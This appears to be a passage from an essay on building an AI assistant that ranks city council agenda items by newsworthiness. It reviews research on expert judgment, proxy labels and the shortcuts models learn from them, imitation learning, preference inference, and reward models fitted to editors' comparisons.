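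Even if editors can't explain their judgments, they may follow a consistent policy that a statistician could infer from their decisions. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1950s, and their results reflected poorly on experts.

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) could find no study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same information.

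Unlike those formulas, which were fitted to outcomes, the ones in Lewis Goldberg's study of clinicians, mentioned earlier, were fitted only to the experts' ratings. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used psychologists' ratings of 861 patients, each of whom had 11 test scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced the ratings. The weighted sum of the scores had a correlation of 0.77 with a typical psychologist's ratings, even though psychologists commonly believed that the difference between psychotic and neurotic patients lay in complicated patterns of scores, which a simple weighted sum should have captured poorly.

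The sums' advantage in accuracy was small. A typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the typical sum had 0.31. The sum was more accurate for 86 percent of the psychologists. Goldberg's analysis also shows where the difference came from:

expert's accuracy = (formula's accuracy × formula's fit to the expert) + valid judgment that the formula misses

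For the typical psychologist, this is (0.31 × 0.77) + 0.046, or about 0.28. The last term is the study's closest measure of a skill that no weighted sum can express, and that skill apparently added about 0.05. But the psychologists lost about 0.07 by departing from their own formulas, which reduced the first term from 0.31 to 0.24. They would have done slightly better, at 0.31, by following their formulas exactly, even without the extra skill.

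To test whether the formulas had captured the experts' tacit knowledge, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, chose weights at random, ensuring only that each variable counted in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome in five data sets.

| What people predicted | People | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
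| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights learned from the judges, and equal weights did better, so the judges' weights added little. People's contribution was knowing which variables to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the coded features did.

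If editors are similar, much of their skill lies in noticing things. A formula can add points for a possible favor, but only after someone notices that the restaurant owner and the council member are brothers.

Weights matter more than the table suggests, because a newsroom has to choose its top three stories. Suppose one editor counts impact twice as heavily as surprise, and another does the reverse. If the two features are unrelated and vary equally, the editors' totals will still correlate at 0.80, so they will agree about most of the agenda but disagree about the third story.

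All the figures in the table also depend on a known outcome, which newsrooms lack. Goldberg intended his method for cases where nobody knows the outcome, such as calls to a suicide prevention center, and argued that his results should carry over. That is plausible for the callers, because each one either will or won't attempt suicide, whether or not the center finds out. But there may be no comparable fact about the liquor license, so if a formula disagrees with the editors, nobody can check whether it removed noise from their judgment or missed something they saw.

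The 0.77 figure is different because it measures only how well a formula reproduced a psychologist's ratings, so it doesn't depend on any diagnosis. These studies are good evidence that a model can recover a policy that a person follows but can't state, but much weaker evidence that a model of an editor would judge news better than the editor.

### Disputes that examples cannot settle

So far the difficulty has been that editors know more than they can say. The argument over the liquor license is a different problem, because both editors can explain their positions. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, inevitably involve endless disputes about their proper use, and he gave seven conditions for such a concept.

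| Gallie's condition | Does newsworthiness meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept ascribes value to something | Yes. A newsworthy event deserves a report. |
| The thing valued is complex | Yes. Impact, surprise and closeness can all contribute. |
| People can rank its parts differently | Yes. One editor puts household costs first, the other favors. |
| Its meaning can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Nobody in 1965 would have listed shareability. |
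| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | Sometimes. The two editors do, but much of the judging at DR was silent. |
| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Doubtful. |
| Their competition helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Unclear. |

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish a real dispute from a confusion in which people use one word for two different things. American editors may all admire The Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, but the first editor could reasonably say that a small-town paper has other duties. Newsworthiness is clearly contested, but there is a weaker case that it is essentially contested in Gallie's sense.

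Even if the two editors mean different things by "newsworthy", clearing that up would not end their dispute. They could agree on one list of items that affect household budgets and another of possible favors, but they would still have room for only three stories and would disagree about which ones to run.

Writing criteria down can also start disputes. Schultz divides values into those that journalists take for granted, those they state and agree on, and those they state and dispute. A value leaves the first group once someone states it. The Danish conferences spent most of their time on hard news, such as politics and the economy, and often assigned softer stories without discussion. Men mostly covered the hard subjects, which carried more prestige and pay, while women typically covered family and lifestyle. If DR had written "hard news first" into a specification, some of its staff might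 well have objected.

Examples can help an assistant learn what an editor can't put into words, but they don't settle disagreements between editors. Suppose the first editor and the colleague each rank the same 200 old agendas. An assistant trained on the first editor's rankings could learn to spot threats to household budgets, including some that the editor couldn't have described. One trained on the colleague's rankings could become equally good at spotting favors. If each editor ranked 200 more agendas, both assistants would improve, but the newsroom still wouldn't know which one to use.

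People can sometimes narrow such a dispute by separating the facts from the values. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over whether the city's police should switch to hollow-point bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should do and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight stopping power against the risk of injury, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally and arrived at a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and a lower risk of serious injury. The city council accepted it.

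The new bullet had more impact and was more surprising than the old one, so choosing it required no trade-off. The council newsroom does face a trade-off, because the water rates have more impact but the liquor license is more surprising.

### Gaps that outside norms fill

Instructions with gaps can still work well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems with contracts, which also can't cover everything. The parties to a contract can't foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open until they know more.

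In their main example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase then appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gap. She knows that if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and she might feel ashamed.

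A new reporter fills gaps in much the same way. If an editor asks her to look for costly items that the council will approve without discussion, she will skip the road salt and report the paving company, because she can imagine what the editor would say about the opposite choice. A language model trained on a great deal of news might do this too, but it is less likely to have information that everybody in town knows, such as the fact that the salt supplier's owner paid for the mayor's last campaign.

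Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out which norms apply where they operate. They think building one community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, a robot carrying boxes might be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong even then if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

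Economists have pointed out that if a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Precise criteria for newsworthiness could cause a similar problem. An assistant can score dollar amounts exactly but can only guess at favors, so a precise rule about money could push the liquor license down the list even if the editors care about money and favors equally. The editors might get better rankings by leaving that rule out.

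Outside norms help less when people disagree about the norms themselves. In that case, a court can supply the missing term, and the parties have to accept it. Similarly, a chief editor can give the third place to the license story. This settles the matter for tonight, but it doesn't show that the other editor misunderstood what news is.

The argument against specification therefore proves only a narrower conclusion than its fourth line, which is that a list of criteria can't by itself determine the right ranking of every agenda, because applying the list takes judgment that the list doesn't contain. New reporters acquire that judgment without ever seeing a complete list, and the argument doesn't show that a machine can't. But Wittgenstein's pupil misunderstood his examples as well as his rule, so the editors will have to check how their assistant ranks agendas that its training examples didn't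 cover.

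## Learning from editors' past decisions

The editors may not be able to write down everything they look for, but they can show the assistant what they have chosen before. The newsroom has five years of council agendas, so a developer can mark which items became stories, train a model on some of the agendas to predict the marks, and test it on the rest.

These marks are a proxy label, a recorded trace that the developer uses in place of the judgment itself. A story's length or its place on the homepage could also serve as proxies. Training runs just as smoothly on a bad proxy as on a good one, so the developer has to check what the model learned as well as how accurately it predicts the label.

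### Front pages

The computer scientist Alexander Spangher has tried several traces with different groups of colleagues. An early one was whether an article ran on the front page. In *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora*, Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2021) used weekday articles that The New York Times published between 1987 and 2007. They trained text classifiers on equal numbers of front-page and other articles from the years up to 2001, then tested them on about 221,000 later articles, of which 5 percent had run on the front page.

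They measured success by AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen front-page article higher than a randomly chosen article from elsewhere in the paper. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The best model, based on the language model RoBERTa, reached 0.93. But front-page stories are rare, so if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, only a little over half of the articles in the model's top 5 percent would have been front-page stories.

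The researchers then looked for what the models had learned. When they gave RoBERTa only the events described in each article, its AUC fell to 0.76. The software that extracted the events may have lost some detail, but the drop suggests that much of the signal was in the wording. A related model gave the most weight to words such as "threatens", "startling" and "stunned" in front-page articles, and to words such as "Suffolk", "Connecticut" and "Knicks" in other articles. A simpler model treated the phrase "survived wife", which comes from obituaries, as evidence that an article was not on the front page.

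The Times prints suburban news, basketball and obituaries in separate sections, so the models had partly learned how the paper arranges its pages. That helps predict the Times's front page, but it would work very badly at a local paper, where almost every important story names a nearby town.

Even so, the models did fairly well on documents that no newspaper had written. A journalist who had taken part in layout decisions at a national newspaper read 100 documents of each of three kinds and marked the ones that deserved a reporter. The best model's AUC was 0.88 for state bills, 0.79 for Los Angeles city council minutes and 0.70 for appeals court opinions. One person's opinion of 300 documents is a small test, but these results are clearly better than guessing. One top-ranked council item would have withheld funds for the 2026 World Cup unless U.S. Soccer paid its women's team fairly. That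 item has an obvious national angle, and nothing in the training data would have taught the models to favor one that matters only to people in Los Angeles.

### What a city paper covered

For a council assistant, a more natural record of editors' decisions is whether the local paper covered an item. In *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2024), Spangher and colleagues linked policy items from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors to San Francisco Chronicle articles. They then trained models to predict which items the Chronicle would cover, reaching an F1 score of 58.9 out of 100.

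F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the items a model flags that the paper really covered, and recall is the share of the covered items that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a newspaper covers 10 items out of 100. A model that flags all 100 has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of only 10 percent, so its F1 is 18. A model that flags 10 items and gets 6 right has a precision and recall of 60 percent, so its F1 is 60, which is about as good as the San Francisco result.

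Journalists also preferred the model's lists to random ones 84 percent of the time. Random lists are easy to beat because most council business is routine, such as road-salt contracts. A comparison with what a reporter finds by skimming the agenda for ten minutes would be more useful to an editor.

This trace has an important advantage over the front page. In the 2021 study, even the "less newsworthy" examples were stories that the Times had chosen to print, so the data contained nothing that an editor had rejected. The San Francisco data include the items that the Chronicle ignored.

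### Size and position on a homepage

On a homepage, editors also show which of two published stories they think is more important. Spangher and colleagues collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages between 2019 and 2024. They trained software to draw a box around each article, including its headline, summary and picture. For pairs of neighboring articles, they used the boxes to infer which one the editors had preferred. They then trained a small language model to predict the preferred article from the text of both.

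A story that leads the page on a quiet Tuesday might be far down it on election day, which was a problem for the front-page study. Comparing two articles from the same page deals with this because both faced the same competition.

The researchers tried three rules for deciding which article the editors had preferred. For The New York Times, they also compared the resulting models with journalists' choices on 100 pairs. The table gives the best model's F1 scores.

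| The editors preferred the article with | F1 at predicting the rule's labels | F1 against journalists' choices |
|---|---|---|
| the larger box | 93.1 | 31.1 |
| the higher or more leftward position | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| a combination of position and size | 75.2 | 70.4 |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would choose the size rule, which is by far the worst of the three at capturing what journalists think.

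The model probably succeeded at predicting size by relying on text length. It read each article's text as it appeared on the homepage, where a larger box usually has room for a longer headline and a summary, so it could predict which box was larger without learning anything about news. Spangher and colleagues don't say whether this happened, but they mention that editors signal importance online with longer headlines and extended summaries.

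If the journalists chose the first article in half of the pairs, coin flips would score about 50, well above the model's 31. The model may have tended to choose the article that journalists considered less important, which is possible on a page that gives its largest pictures to features. But F1 in this test measures how well a model finds the pairs in which the first article wins, so the score also falls if the model rarely picks the first article. We can't tell from the published scores which happened.

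The combined rule favors an article that has either more space or a better position, with a focus on the largest tenth of articles, so it is unclear which article it should favor when one is larger and the other is higher. Its labels were also much harder to predict than labels based on size. But the model trained on them came closest to the journalists' judgments, with an F1 of 70. The journalists' kappa of about 0.6 corresponds to agreement on roughly 80 percent of pairs, so the model matched them somewhat less well than they matched one another.

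The council newsroom could repeat this check in an afternoon. Before training anything, it could have its editors compare 100 pairs of old agenda items, then test which trace best matches their judgments: whether the paper ran a story, how long the story was, or whether it made the front page. If story length turns out to reflect mainly which reporter wrote the story, the newsroom can avoid training on five years of story lengths.

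The researchers ran this check only for the Times, which they chose because it has full-time homepage editors and meticulous rules. At 13 other outlets, they tested only whether models could predict the labels. The F1 scores ranged from 81 for The Daily Climate to 17.5 for Ars Technica, with Breitbart at 23. A high score at these outlets does not rule out the problem that affected the size rule.

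Spangher and colleagues also used the homepage models to rank San Francisco policy items, and showed journalists summaries of each model's top ten. Of 100 journalists, 81 percent said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. The examples are less encouraging. The Wall Street Journal model's top ten included contract modifications, the Fox News model's included appointments to advisory committees, and the Times model's included commemorative events. Neither editor picked the closest matches on the ten-item agenda, which are the road-salt contract, the library board and the swim team. Some of the San Francisco items may have been more interesting than they sound, but Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that some choices seemed random. The models' training data probably included nothing as dull as a contract modification, because no editor would put one on a homepage.

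### Shortcuts

A later project searched systematically for ways in which a model can predict editors' choices without learning their judgment. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, again used homepages, and tried to predict whether an article was in the upper or lower half of the area near the top of the page. Their first version had an AUC of 0.989, which was too good to be true. They found several reasons:

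- One site had 34 percent of its articles in the upper half and another had 73 percent, so a model could do well just by recognizing the site.
- The model also received the page's other headlines, in order. An article's place in that list gave away its place on the page.
- Almost every headline also appeared in the lists attached to other articles, so the model had already seen much of the test material during training.
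- Disasters and breaking news were mostly high on the page, and lifestyle stories were mostly low.

After the researchers dealt with all of these and cleaned up the text, the AUC was about 0.63. When a model is given two articles from the same homepage and only has to pick the one placed higher, the figure is about 0.65.

The first three reasons are plainly shortcuts, but the fourth is debatable. An editor who puts an earthquake above a recipe is exercising news judgment, even if the case is easy. The researchers removed such decisions by making the topics equally common in both halves of the area, and this lowered the AUC more than any other step. The final figure is therefore best read as a measure of how well a model can predict placement among stories on similar topics. It understates how much a model could learn about news from the archive.

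The same project studied which press releases led to news stories. A model based only on how often the press had covered a company's other releases had an AUC of 0.67. Using it to choose stories would have directed journalists to companies they already wrote about. To prevent this, the researchers tested their models only on companies absent from the training data. A model trained on the text still predicted which releases at least three outlets would cover, with an AUC of 0.774.

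They compared this model with one that used only explicit criteria. Language models had studied past decisions and proposed the criteria, and other software then scored each release on them. This version reached 0.744. Since guessing gives 0.5, the criteria captured most of what the first model had learned:

(0.744 − 0.5) / (0.774 − 0.5) = 0.89

The remaining 11 percent may be tacit judgment, or it may be another shortcut that nobody has found, which is why Spangher and colleagues call it a gap. Either way, the archive may be most useful to the council newsroom as a source of better criteria. If software studies five years of coverage and proposes "the paper covers rezonings when a school is involved", the editors can read that sentence and decide whether they agree with it, which they can't do with the millions of numbers inside a trained model.

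### Learning the supply

Even without these shortcuts, a record of past decisions reflects what was available as well as what editors preferred. As mentioned earlier, *News Selection Patterns Among Iowa Dailies* (1965), by David Gold and Jerry Simmons, found that 24 papers' mixes of topics closely followed the wire's. Gold and Simmons suggested that the papers' editors might have had similar news judgment to the wire's editors, or might have accepted the wire's mix uncritically. They couldn't tell which from their data, because the wire's mix was the only one the papers received.

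To distinguish between these explanations, Whitney and Becker varied the mix of stories. In May 1979, they gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Columbus and Dayton two decks of 98 cards and asked them to choose 21 stories from each deck. Each card had the first paragraph of a story. One deck had roughly the usual mix of seven categories, with 24 international stories and 5 about labor. The other had 14 stories in every category. The researchers used newsworthiness ratings from five journalism teachers and staff to make each category about equally newsworthy in both decks.

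The table shows how the editors divided their choices, and the selection rates are calculated from those shares. For example, labor received 5.3 percent of the 21 choices in the usual deck, which is 1.1 stories out of 5, a selection rate of 22 percent.

| Category | Usual deck: stories offered | Usual deck: share of choices | Usual deck: selection rate | Equal deck: share of choices | Equal deck: selection rate |
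|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 5 | 5.3% | 22% | 11.0% | 17% |
| Accidents and disasters | 7 | 7.3% | 22% | 20.7% | 31% |
| Crime and vice | 11 | 14.5% | 28% | 16.0% | 24% |
| Human interest | 14 | 17.9% | 27% | 11.7% | 18% |
| National | 16 | 19.8% | 26% | 22.2% | 33% |
| Political | 21 | 21.7% | 22% | 9.7% | 15% |
| International | 24 | 13.4% | 12% | 8.7% | 13% |

In the usual deck, editors chose more stories from the categories that had more, with a correlation of 0.71, or 0.97 if international news is left out. In the equal deck, they didn't favor political and international stories, as they should have if they shared the wire's priorities. The correlation between the usual supply and their choices from the equal deck was −0.41, which was not statistically significant. Whitney and Becker concluded that editors largely accept the mix they receive.

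The first correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An editor who drew 21 cards at random would also tend to end up with more political stories than labor stories, because the deck contained more of them. A better sign that the mix influenced the editors is that newspaper and television editors differed considerably in the categories they chose from the equal deck but chose nearly the same ones from the usual deck.

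The experiment also doesn't rule out that the editors shared some values. The selection rates in the two decks are correlated at about 0.49, mainly because the editors passed over international news both times. With only seven categories, that figure and the −0.41 could both easily be due to chance. A single popular story can also distort the result for a category. In the equal deck, 38 of the 46 editors chose the same story, and those choices make up almost 4 percent of all the choices from that deck.

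The table shows how a model could learn the wrong thing. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the stories that editors chose from the usual deck. The model will learn to include four times as many political stories as labor stories. But the editors chose 22 percent of the stories in each category, so they showed no preference between them. If a wave of strikes then filled the wire with labor news, the model would still select mostly politics.

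The developer can avoid this by keeping the rejected stories and training the model to choose among everything available that day. Most newspaper archives don't contain the rejects. Mr. Gates's week is an exception only because White had him save the stories he rejected.

### Items that nobody considered

The council newsroom has kept its agendas, so it knows which items were available, but not why most of them never became stories. An editor may have found an item dull, liked it but had nobody to send, or never seen it.

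If reporters had read a random third of each agenda, every newsworthy item would have been a third as likely to become a story. A model trained on the record would predict too little coverage but could still rank the items correctly.

However, reporters don't read at random. If they never attend the public works committee, the model will rank the committee's items near the bottom, even though the newsroom most needs help with the items its reporters miss. The model did the same with liquor licenses when nobody had time to look up the owners.

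From now on, whenever the editors reject an item, they could pick a reason from a short menu, such as "not newsworthy", "no reporter free" or "already covered". This takes only a few seconds per item, and the developer could then count only "not newsworthy" as a judgment about the item's worth. It wouldn't fix the old archive, but the developer could at least remove meetings that no reporter attended, so that the model doesn't learn anything from the lack of coverage.

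### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

So far, the assistant has only ranked agendas. A mistake in tonight's ranking doesn't change next week's agenda, so its mistakes don't compound. This changes if the assistant acts on its own choices.

Suppose the newsroom lets the assistant decide which stories to follow from month to month, using the paper's earlier coverage as a guide. In the archive, editors covered large housing projects from the first hearing onward, so later hearings always had earlier stories attached. If the assistant overlooks the first hearing on the 180 apartments, the second will have no earlier stories attached. Archived items without earlier coverage were mostly minor, so the assistant may skip the second hearing too, and then the third.

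An imitator learns from situations that the expert got into. Once it makes a mistake, it may reach a situation the expert would have avoided, where it has no good examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that in the worst case, the total loss from the mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

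For example, suppose that at each meeting the assistant has a 2 percent chance of making its first mistake on a story. If each mistake affects only the meeting where it happens, the assistant will get an average of 0.4 out of 20 meetings wrong. If the first mistake also spoils every later meeting, the average is about 3.7.

| Meetings | Wrong on average if mistakes stay separate | Wrong on average if the first mistake spoils the rest |
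|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

An actual newsroom would probably do better than the last column shows, because a resident might complain or a rival paper might run the missed story, and the assistant would then recover. More archive data of the same kind would make the first mistake rarer, but it would do little to teach the assistant how to recover. Editors rarely missed large stories, so the archive has few examples of them catching up.

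In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy. The imitator acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached, and the developer adds those answers to the training data. Here, an editor would look at the second hearing on the apartments and tell the assistant to write a longer story that explains what readers missed.

### Separating what editors value from how they err

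Suppose two other editors have each covered the same council for five years, and neither has ever run a story about a lawsuit settlement. The first reads every settlement and considers them a routine cost of running a city. The second would put most settlements on the front page but has never seen one, because the council lists them at the end of a 40-page document and the editor stops reading at page 10.

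Their records are identical, so a model trained on either will make the same predictions. That's fine if the newsroom only wants to predict what these editors will publish. But if it wants the assistant to help them, the difference between the editors matters, because the first will be annoyed if the assistant keeps flagging settlements and the second will be grateful.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer someone's goals from their behavior. They found that even if a person always pursues their goals perfectly, many different goals fit the same behavior. One explanation that always fits is that the person has no goals at all, because then every action is as good as any other.

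In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann extended the problem to people who make mistakes. To explain their behavior, we have to infer both what they want and how they turn it into decisions. We can make the behavior fit any goal by changing our account of their mistakes.

| Possible explanation for five years without a settlement story | What the assistant should do |
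|---|---|
| The editor thinks settlements are dull and reads the whole agenda. | Rank them low |
| The editor thinks settlements are important and stops at page 10. | Rank them high |
| The editor thinks settlements are important and always does the opposite of what seems best. | Rank them high |
| The editor doesn't care what the paper prints. | Nothing in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. For instance, "does the opposite of what seems best" is only slightly longer than "does what seems best".

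We can still work out what an editor values by making the kind of assumptions people make about one another every day. If we assume that editors care about their paper and don't consistently defeat their own aims, we can dismiss the last two rows. These assumptions are modest, but we can't prove them from the record of the editors' decisions.

The first two rows are both reasonable, so the newsroom needs more evidence to choose between them. For the next few months, it could move settlements to the first page of each editor's copy of the agenda. If an editor then starts covering them, the editor probably didn't cover them over the past five years because they never read that far. This assumes that moving a settlement to the first page doesn't make it more important, which few editors would dispute.

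The newsroom could also show each editor an old settlement and ask about it. The first will probably be uninterested, and the second may ask how the paper missed it.

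## Learning from editors' and readers' feedback

An assistant can learn roughly as new reporters do, by showing an editor an old settlement and watching the reaction. Reporters hand in ideas and stories, see what the editors do with them, and adjust. The assistant can also pick up some of the bad habits that reporters learn this way.

### How reporters learn what editors want

Breed (1955), in *Social Control in the Newsroom*, interviewed some 120 journalists, mostly in the northeastern United States, to find out how they learned their paper's "policy", meaning its slant on subjects such as politics, business and labor. Policy differs from news judgment, but papers enforced it mostly through news decisions, by leaving some stories out and burying others on inside pages.

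No newspaper in his sample had a training program, and reporters insisted that nobody had ever told them how to slant a story. They had learned "by osmosis", reading their own paper, copying what they saw there, and noticing which of their phrases the editor crossed out. These deletions taught them what to leave out of later stories. Even a vague reprimand could change coverage. One reporter was following a union's preparations for a strike until the boss "said something about it", and after that the paper covered the preparations less.

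Reporters also passed lessons on to one another. When Breed worked for a Hearst paper in Oakland, an older colleague told him to begin his report on a patriotic celebration with bands playing and flags flying. Reese and Ballinger quote him recalling that a year later he gave a younger reporter the same advice, and she took it.

Danish trainees were still learning in much the same way more than half a century later. In *Socializing Journalist Trainees in the Newsroom*, Gravengaard and Rimestad (2014) analyzed conversations in which trainees discussed story ideas with their editors. According to Gravengaard's chapter in *Investigating Journalism Practices*, edited by Burger (2018), the pair followed 12 interns at two television stations and four newspapers before, during and after a year in the newsroom.

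Some of the feedback was explicit. An editor told an intern that their story about a fatal accident involving schoolchildren was the best the paper had, and gave it four or five pages. Much of the feedback was implicit. In meetings, editors let interns talk for minutes about a success and cut them off when an idea seemed irrelevant.

The interns mostly got a verdict and had to guess the reason. One said they had sometimes wondered why an idea was dropped, and that "you can just feel" when the newsroom isn't going to write a story. The editors may not always have been able to explain their verdicts. An experienced journalist who tried to tell three interns why a headline was weak could only say that he didn't know if he would click on it, and that it was difficult to pinpoint the problem.

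An editor's verdict without a reason has several possible explanations, as does an editor's past record. If an editor turns down an intern's pitch about the water rates, the intern might conclude that utility bills are dull, that the paper has covered them enough, that the pitch was too long, or that the editor is friends with the head of the utility. Gravengaard argues that interns would learn faster if editors told them exactly what was good or bad about their work. This is plausible, although her study didn't compare interns who got reasons with interns who didn't.

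Feedback also teaches people to please whoever gives it. One of Breed's reporters had to get out of bed to deal with a story about a firm moving to town, because the publisher, a Chamber of Commerce official, took a personal interest in such things. After a few episodes like this, the reporter said, "I learn to try and guess what the boss will want." This publisher was one of the most dictatorial in the study, but reporters commonly learned to predict judgments they didn't share. Of 72 reporters, 42 held more liberal views than their publisher's policy, yet Breed found nobody who persistently violated it.

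The council newsroom should expect the same from its assistant. If an editor keeps rejecting stories about a friend's company, the assistant will learn to rank such stories low, because the rejections look just like the editor's professional judgments.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers of language models collect verdicts like these in bulk. For the council newsroom, the procedure would have three steps.

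1. The assistant writes short pitches, each explaining why an agenda item might make a story. Editors read two at a time and pick the better one.
2. A developer uses these picks to fit a reward model, which reads a pitch and gives it a score. The developer adjusts the model until the pitches that editors picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
3. The developer trains the assistant against the reward model. The assistant writes new pitches, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of pitches more likely.

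The third step may need far more scores than editors have time to give, so the reward model supplies them. If the newsroom only wants to sort ten agenda items, it can stop after the second step and use the reward model's scores. It needs the third step when the assistant has to write something.

To turn picks into scores, developers commonly use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

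probability that editors prefer A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50 percent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 percent, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88 percent.

Suppose 20 editors from papers around the region compare three of the council items, with these invented results:

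| Pair | Votes | Odds | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police settlement or water rates | 15 to 5 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Water rates or liquor license | 15 to 5 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Police settlement or liquor license | 18 to 2 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the license gets a score of 0, the water rates get 1.10 and the settlement gets 2.20, and these three numbers reproduce all the votes. The developer could have predicted the last row from the other two, because the formula implies that odds multiply, and 3 × 3 = 9.

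Real votes rarely fit the scores this exactly. If the settlement had beaten the license by only 14 to 6, no three scores could have matched all the results. The best fit would put neighboring items 0.66 apart and predict votes of about 13 to 7, 13 to 7 and 16 to 4. Editors can easily produce such a pattern by considering different things in different pairs, which a single score per item can't represent. For example, they may notice that the council can still refuse the license when they compare it with the settlement, but think about how many households pay for water when they compare it with the water rates.

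The scores also measure how consistently editors agree, which isn't the same as how much a story matters. All 20 editors might prefer the library appointments to the road-salt contract, though neither is worth an evening of a reporter's time. That unanimous vote would push the scores of those two items further apart than the scores of the police settlement and the water rates.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

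Editors can respond to the assistant in other ways than by choosing between two pitches, and readers respond too.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as 4 out of 5 | Whether an item seems good enough to cover | How strict this editor is compared with others | Seconds per item |
| Comparison | Which of two items is better | Whether either deserves a story | Seconds per pair, but there are many pairs |
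| Edit | What the editor would have done instead | Why, and whether the editor looked at the rest | Almost nothing extra if the editor has to edit anyway |
| Written reason | A consideration that may apply to other items | Anything the editor can't or won't put into words | A minute or more |
| Reader's click | What one reader opened from one page | Whether the reader thought it important | Almost nothing |

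Comparisons are popular because they avoid the problem of differing strictness, which led some of the European broadcasters' editors to give far higher scores than others. But they are an inefficient way to learn how an editor would order a short list. Ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and identifying the editor's order takes at least 22 yes-or-no comparisons. An editor who ranks the whole agenda provides the same information at once.

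Edits are also efficient, because a single move can provide several comparisons. An editor who moves the liquor license from eighth place to second has ranked it above the six items it passed. The items left in place are harder to interpret, because the editor may have agreed with their positions or may have stopped reading after the top three.

Editors can't correct decisions they never see. Breed found several reporters who disliked their paper's policy and quietly suppressed stories that would have served it. Their editors weren't at the police station or city hall, so they had no way to object. Editors who see only an assistant's top three items also can't object to what it leaves out, though the assistant has no motive to suppress stories. The newsroom could include the rejected items in its monthly random check.

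Written reasons take the most effort to give, so it makes sense to ask for them selectively. An explanation adds little when the assistant and the editor both put the police settlement first, but it may be very useful when the editor moves the license story up six places from where the assistant ranked it.

### Clicks depend on the rest of the page

Clicks are by far the most plentiful feedback, but Kim and Lu's experiment with the Apple News layout shows why the share of readers who click on a story is a poor measure of its worth.

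The headlines were drawn at random from a pool of 17, so different participants saw the same headline alongside different alternatives. One headline was about the activist James O'Keefe threatening to release leaked newsroom footage. Participants had rated it below average for newsworthiness, and a statistical model that ignored the other headlines predicted that people would choose it 20.5 percent of the time. When the model included the other headlines, the prediction ranged from 16.5 percent against strong competition to 27.5 percent against weak competition.

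Kim and Lu's results are consistent with each headline having a fixed worth, although they conclude that newsworthiness itself depends on the alternatives. Each participant had to choose exactly one of four headlines, so a headline's chances had to fall when the others got better, even if everyone gave each headline a fixed worth. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose readers value the three council stories exactly as the 20 editors did. If a page offers only the water rates and the liquor license, 75 percent of readers will choose the water rates. If the paper adds the police settlement and readers value the stories as before, the water rates' share falls to 3 out of 13, or 23 percent.

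If the website records every story the reader could see at the moment of the click, a developer can recover stable scores by fitting the same kind of formula with all those stories in the denominator. Raw click counts, which most newsrooms have, aren't enough to do this.

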